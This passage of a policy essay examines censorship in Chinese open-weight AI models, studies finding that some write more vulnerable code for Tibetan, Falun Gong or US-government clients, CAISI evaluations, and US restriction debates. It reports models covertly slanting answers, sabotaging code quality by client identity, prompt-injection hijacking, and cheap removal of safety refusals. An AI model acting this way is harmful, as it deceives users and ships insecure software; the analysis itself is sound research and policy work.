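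Outsiders can check a November release more easily. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents another version of Qwen3.8-27B, along with its weights, its training data and the 803 prompts used to evaluate it. Nous trained the model "to reinforce Western values", which goes beyond removing censorship and gives the model its own slant. The company openly acknowledges this and argues that the leading AI labs share a similar worldview, that all of them have shown political bias, and that open models let people choose an alternative.

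### Who gets the modified version

A modified model helps only the people who use it, and most people probably use whatever version they are given. Someone who opens DeepSeek's app can't change the weights. A business that rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company may well get the developer's unmodified version. Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud and found the same two kinds of censorship as in R1, though at a significantly lower rate.

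Developers presumably made most of Qwen's derivatives for nonpolitical reasons, such as improving performance in a particular language or industry, and left the political answers unchanged. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) treat such derivatives as a channel for ideology in their own right. Users who don't know that a derivative is based on Qwen have no reason to look for an uncensored version.

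Developers also have to notice the problem before they can fix it, and refusals are only part of it. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) argues that Alibaba trained Qwen3 both to refuse some questions and to give positive information about anything related to China. The project's researchers got the model to list the points it would follow when asked about China's international reputation. According to ChinaFile, one point was "Avoid any negative or critical statements".

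Soft censorship is probably harder to remove, too. Casademunt and colleagues expected that a standard technique for suppressing refusals would largely uncensor a model on questions it always refuses, so they preferred questions that drew both true and false answers. No technique fully worked on those.

These objections are strongest for ordinary users and for small companies that adopt a model without changing it. They are much weaker for an organisation with a competent engineer and a reason to care about the answers, because it can test its own copy in the compressed form it will use, then modify that copy or choose another model.

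### Business questions and the security of code

The censorship seems to matter more in finance than in customer service. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that a company's customers are more likely to ask "Where is my order?" than anything about Taiwan or Tiananmen. That is surely right for a customer service bot, but in finance, Perplexity's question about Nvidia and Taiwan is an ordinary one. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that financial firms worry about inherited censorship skewing outputs. It could, for example, affect how a model assesses risk in the Chinese property sector.

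Some security researchers argue that the political training also affects the code the models write, which would matter to far more businesses. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of R1's released weights, without DeepSeek's filters. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions that said who or where the code was for. An AI judge scored the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code, measured against a human's scores.

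Without such a phrase, 19 percent of R1's code had serious vulnerabilities. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent. That difference is less dramatic than the "up to 50%" increase in CrowdStrike's summary suggests. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the difference is roughly 68 vulnerable programs against 48. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions, and with so many comparisons, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The broader pattern is better evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

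R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time. In these cases, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan, but its final answer was an apology that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike found that a distilled version of R1, built on Meta's Llama, often showed even stronger biases in its code. This counts against the claim that distillation removes the problem. A derivative that answers questions about Tiananmen freely might still write worse code for a Tibetan client, which a test of its political answers would not reveal.

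In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The users in the trials appeared to work for different governments or their contractors. According to SimIS's *What's in America's Code?*, a short summary of the results, three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for the US government users. The increase for Qwen3-Coder was about 130 percent. The test included only one American model, so it is hard to tell how unusual such shifts are.

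In its October study, Hirundo had the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. The service had user accounts and stored private text. Hirundo then ran standard attacks on the finished applications. At least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of those written for a US defence contractor, compared with 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client.

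These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance within the task, but Hirundo chose that task from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap in a small earlier sample, so the typical effect is probably smaller. The anoni.net community reports that all three of the study's main gaps lost statistical significance in Hirundo's modified model, which the company takes as proof that the gaps came from the weights. Another comparison still showed a gap between the US contractor and the neutral client. Hirundo thinks the effect had moved from the client's country to the type of organisation.

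None of these tests shows that anyone intended the flaws. They compare finished code, where a deliberate weakness would look the same as an accidental one. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes others. A model that has learned to associate Falun Gong with something bad may then do worse work whenever the name appears. Hirundo also says its study can't show whether the gap is deliberate, and it notes that small models write a lot of vulnerable code anyway.

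Proving intent would probably require evidence from inside the companies, either an instruction or a set of training examples with planted flaws. US officials also fear backdoors in Chinese models that could send users' data elsewhere, but Albergotti reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of them.

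## How US policy has used the claim

US officials have rarely used the censorship claim on its own. In 2025 it was one of several charges against DeepSeek, and the government set out to measure the censorship. By late 2026, as Congress and the White House debated restrictions on Chinese models in general, concerns about security and dependence had largely replaced the censorship claim.

### The charges of 2025

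*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2025, alleges that DeepSeek's app sends data back to China and creates security weaknesses, that the model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law", and that the company probably built the model with stolen American technology and restricted American chips. The data allegation concerns the hosted service, but the censorship allegation also applies to people who run the weights themselves.

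The committee's recommendations had little to do with censorship. The trade site HSToday lists two: to strengthen export controls and address the risks from Chinese models, and to prepare for strategic surprise from advanced AI. Tighter chip controls might slow DeepSeek's next model, but they wouldn't change the answers its existing models give.

In June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban would depend on where a model was developed, so it would cover a Chinese model even if it answered every question about Tiananmen accurately.

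The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, dealt with censorship more directly. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values". It also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to study the leading Chinese models and publish the results.

### What CAISI measured

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on September 30, 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). CAISI used 19 sets of test questions and tasks, some of which it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

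On one set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models did. This became the best-known official figure on the subject. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated it alongside the findings on cost and security.

The announcement contains neither the absolute rates nor a breakdown by language. A fourfold difference could mean 4 percent versus 1 percent or 80 percent versus 20 percent, and a government might reasonably respond very differently in each case.

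In its next evaluation, in November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It published a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the set. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7 percent in English, and its censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

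These scores aren't directly comparable with the September result because CAISI had enlarged the set of questions, but they suggest that even the worst models agree with only a minority of the talking points CAISI looks for. A flat refusal would presumably count as no agreement, so the score probably measures soft censorship better than hard censorship. The low scores in Spanish and Arabic count against the argument about exports, which is largely about countries where few people write to a chatbot in Chinese. However, those scores come from a single model that few people had downloaded.

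CAISI's two evaluations from 2026 contain no political questions at all:

| Models and date of report | Party narratives | Cost | Resistance to hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Four times as many as US models | GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model | R1-0528 12 times likelier than US models to follow malicious instructions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | – | – |
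| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | – | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | – | – | No publicly available attack succeeded |

CAISI does not explain the omission. It is odd for V4 Pro, because Waight and colleagues' project ranked that model the most favourable to China of those it compared.

The other parts of the 2025 case have also changed. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Part of the evidence then was that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model. By May 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro more cost efficient than its closest American rival on most of the benchmarks it compared.

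The charge that Chinese models are vulnerable to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take over an AI agent, had also weakened. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from the company formerly called Zhipu, was probably more robust against such attacks than other open-weight models, though less so than closed American ones. CAISI was now more concerned with misuse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models.

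### Restrictions shelved and revived

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, parts of the administration tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. They considered four measures:

- **Entity List.** The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI labs to its list of restricted foreign organisations.
- **Security advisory.** The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would warn American companies about the labs.
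- **Liability.** An executive order would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- **Supply-chain rules.** Commerce would use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. The idea came back in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was roughly as good as American models and cheaper. By then, some of the opponents had left the White House. Axios's sources cited concerns about backdoors, security and competition, and none mentioned censorship.

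Nor did Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, in a letter to Lutnick on July 29. Cotton (2026) warned of growing dependence on Chinese models and of possible backdoors. He was especially concerned that defence contractors write software with Cursor, a coding tool whose model is derived from Kimi. He cited Booz Allen Hamilton's tests to support the claim that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users. He asked for tighter export controls on chips, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open models.

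Cotton objects to dependence on China, but not to dependence itself. He wants foreign customers to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". American critics attribute much the same ambition to Beijing, and a government in Southeast Asia might be wary of both countries.

That summer, the White House completed a framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily and disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that limits on Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" under separate negotiation.

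Congress meanwhile took up a softer measure, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

### The joint House report

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the fullest official statement of the case so far. Their investigation had begun in April with *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), which stressed cybersecurity and unauthorised distillation of American models. The chairmen did not mention censorship in that announcement or in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the statement that accompanied the results.

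The committees examined three companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of the models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

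The chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are worse, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. Composer 2 is a good example of how hard they are to trace. The evidence that they are hard to replace is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

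The report does add evidence of Chinese intent. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Academy researchers don't set policy, and the government may not be able to make Chinese companies' products hard to give up even if it wants to. But the chairmen also point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

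The chairmen come close to making the censorship claim when they discuss how the models behave. They write that a company that adopts a model also takes in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". However, none of the five findings mentions censorship in its heading. The fifth is that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's account of the report, says the committees cited research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. On the blog's account, the report therefore treats political training as a cause of security flaws, though the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the censorship itself.

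The committees also cite an assessment that someone could cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest model refuses dangerous requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. They present this as a danger, which it is for cyberattacks. But if someone can remove a model's refusals about hacking for a few thousand dollars, they can probably remove its refusals about Tiananmen too, although soft censorship may take more work.

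*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main remedies among the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to have the government evaluate them systematically. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer service under these proposals.

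The administration was considering a still milder step. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

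Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese models it uses through US-based providers. The Chinese embassy objected to politicising technology. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, welcomed the idea and said risks remain even when a company runs a model on its own machines.

### The case against restrictions

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, makes the best-known argument against a ban. He wrote in July that the biggest closed labs, which he called "already a duopoly" by revenue, want Washington to get rid of their open-source rivals. Axios identifies the two as OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its sources said that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. The labs' commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else,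 though it doesn't make the security concern false.

Sacks's other argument is about competitiveness. Many American start-ups build on Chinese models because they are cheap and good, and the alternatives are limited. The highest-ranked American open model was tenth in the ranking the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. A ban would raise these companies' costs while foreign competitors kept using the Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, praised Chinese open models in Beijing in July 2025 as a catalyst for progress everywhere. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it benefits when more people run AI models, whoever made them.

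A ban would also be hard to enforce. Anyone can copy model weights, and millions of copies already exist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Zhipu, for example, is already on the Entity List, yet CAISI staff downloaded its GLM-5.2 model from Hugging Face to test it. A ban would be easier to enforce against cloud companies that host Chinese models, since there are few of them and they follow the law.

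The First Amendment may be a larger obstacle, particularly if censorship is the reason for the ban. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case over a copy of the Peking Review, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. When the Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the app's collection of Americans' data, not on the fear that China would manipulate what users saw. A model running on an American server need not send any data to China, so that justification would be much weaker. The government could still cite cybersecurity, which would be a stronger justification than protecting Americans from the Party's opinions, and courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech.

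### Which remedies the censorship evidence supports

Procurement rules have the strongest support. A government can choose what it buys, and it has good reason not to draft diplomats' briefings with a model that misstates Taiwan's status. However, the evidence favours testing models over a rule based on origin. Ozerov found that some Chinese models give answers openly critical of Beijing, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports that American models' answers in Chinese can lean towards Beijing. Agencies could ask every model they consider the same questions, in the languages they will use, and test the exact version they will run.

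The AI Action Plan already offers a basis for this, since it directs agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". CAISI has the questions and has scored American models on them. A rule based on origin is simpler to apply, and an agency worried about hidden flaws may prefer it, but for reasons of security rather than censorship.

The risk of exporting censorship also depends on how a model is used. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. This was embarrassing for the administration, but few searches of American regulations involve subjects on which the model might repeat the Party's line.

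Disclosure is a fairly suitable response to soft censorship, because readers often can't spot the censorship themselves. A disclosure rule is also easier to defend in court than a ban, since the government often requires companies to state plain facts about their products. The plan Reuters describes is rather blunt, though, because a bare notice would put a retrained model in the same category as an unmodified one. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, told its reporters that it uses a Qwen model it had "substantially retrained" for accuracy and neutrality. A bill of materials that named the base model, described any retraining and reported test results would be more useful, especially for products that answer questions about news, history or finance.

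American open models would give developers an alternative without forbidding anything, and both Sacks and Cotton could support them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes encouraging them with a legal safe harbour for open weights. Of these remedies, only this one could do much for readers outside the United States, who are the main subject of the argument about exported censorship. It would work only if the models were good and cheap enough that people chose them. The models would also need testing, since American developers train on text from Chinese state media too.

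The censorship evidence gives the least support to a general ban. Most American companies use these models in English, in which the models usually repeat the official line less, and for work that seldom touches on Chinese politics. Companies concerned about censorship can retrain a model or, as CTGT's experiment with DeepSeek suggests, distil one without inheriting the censorship. A ban would remove those options without changing the answers Chinese models give users in other countries.
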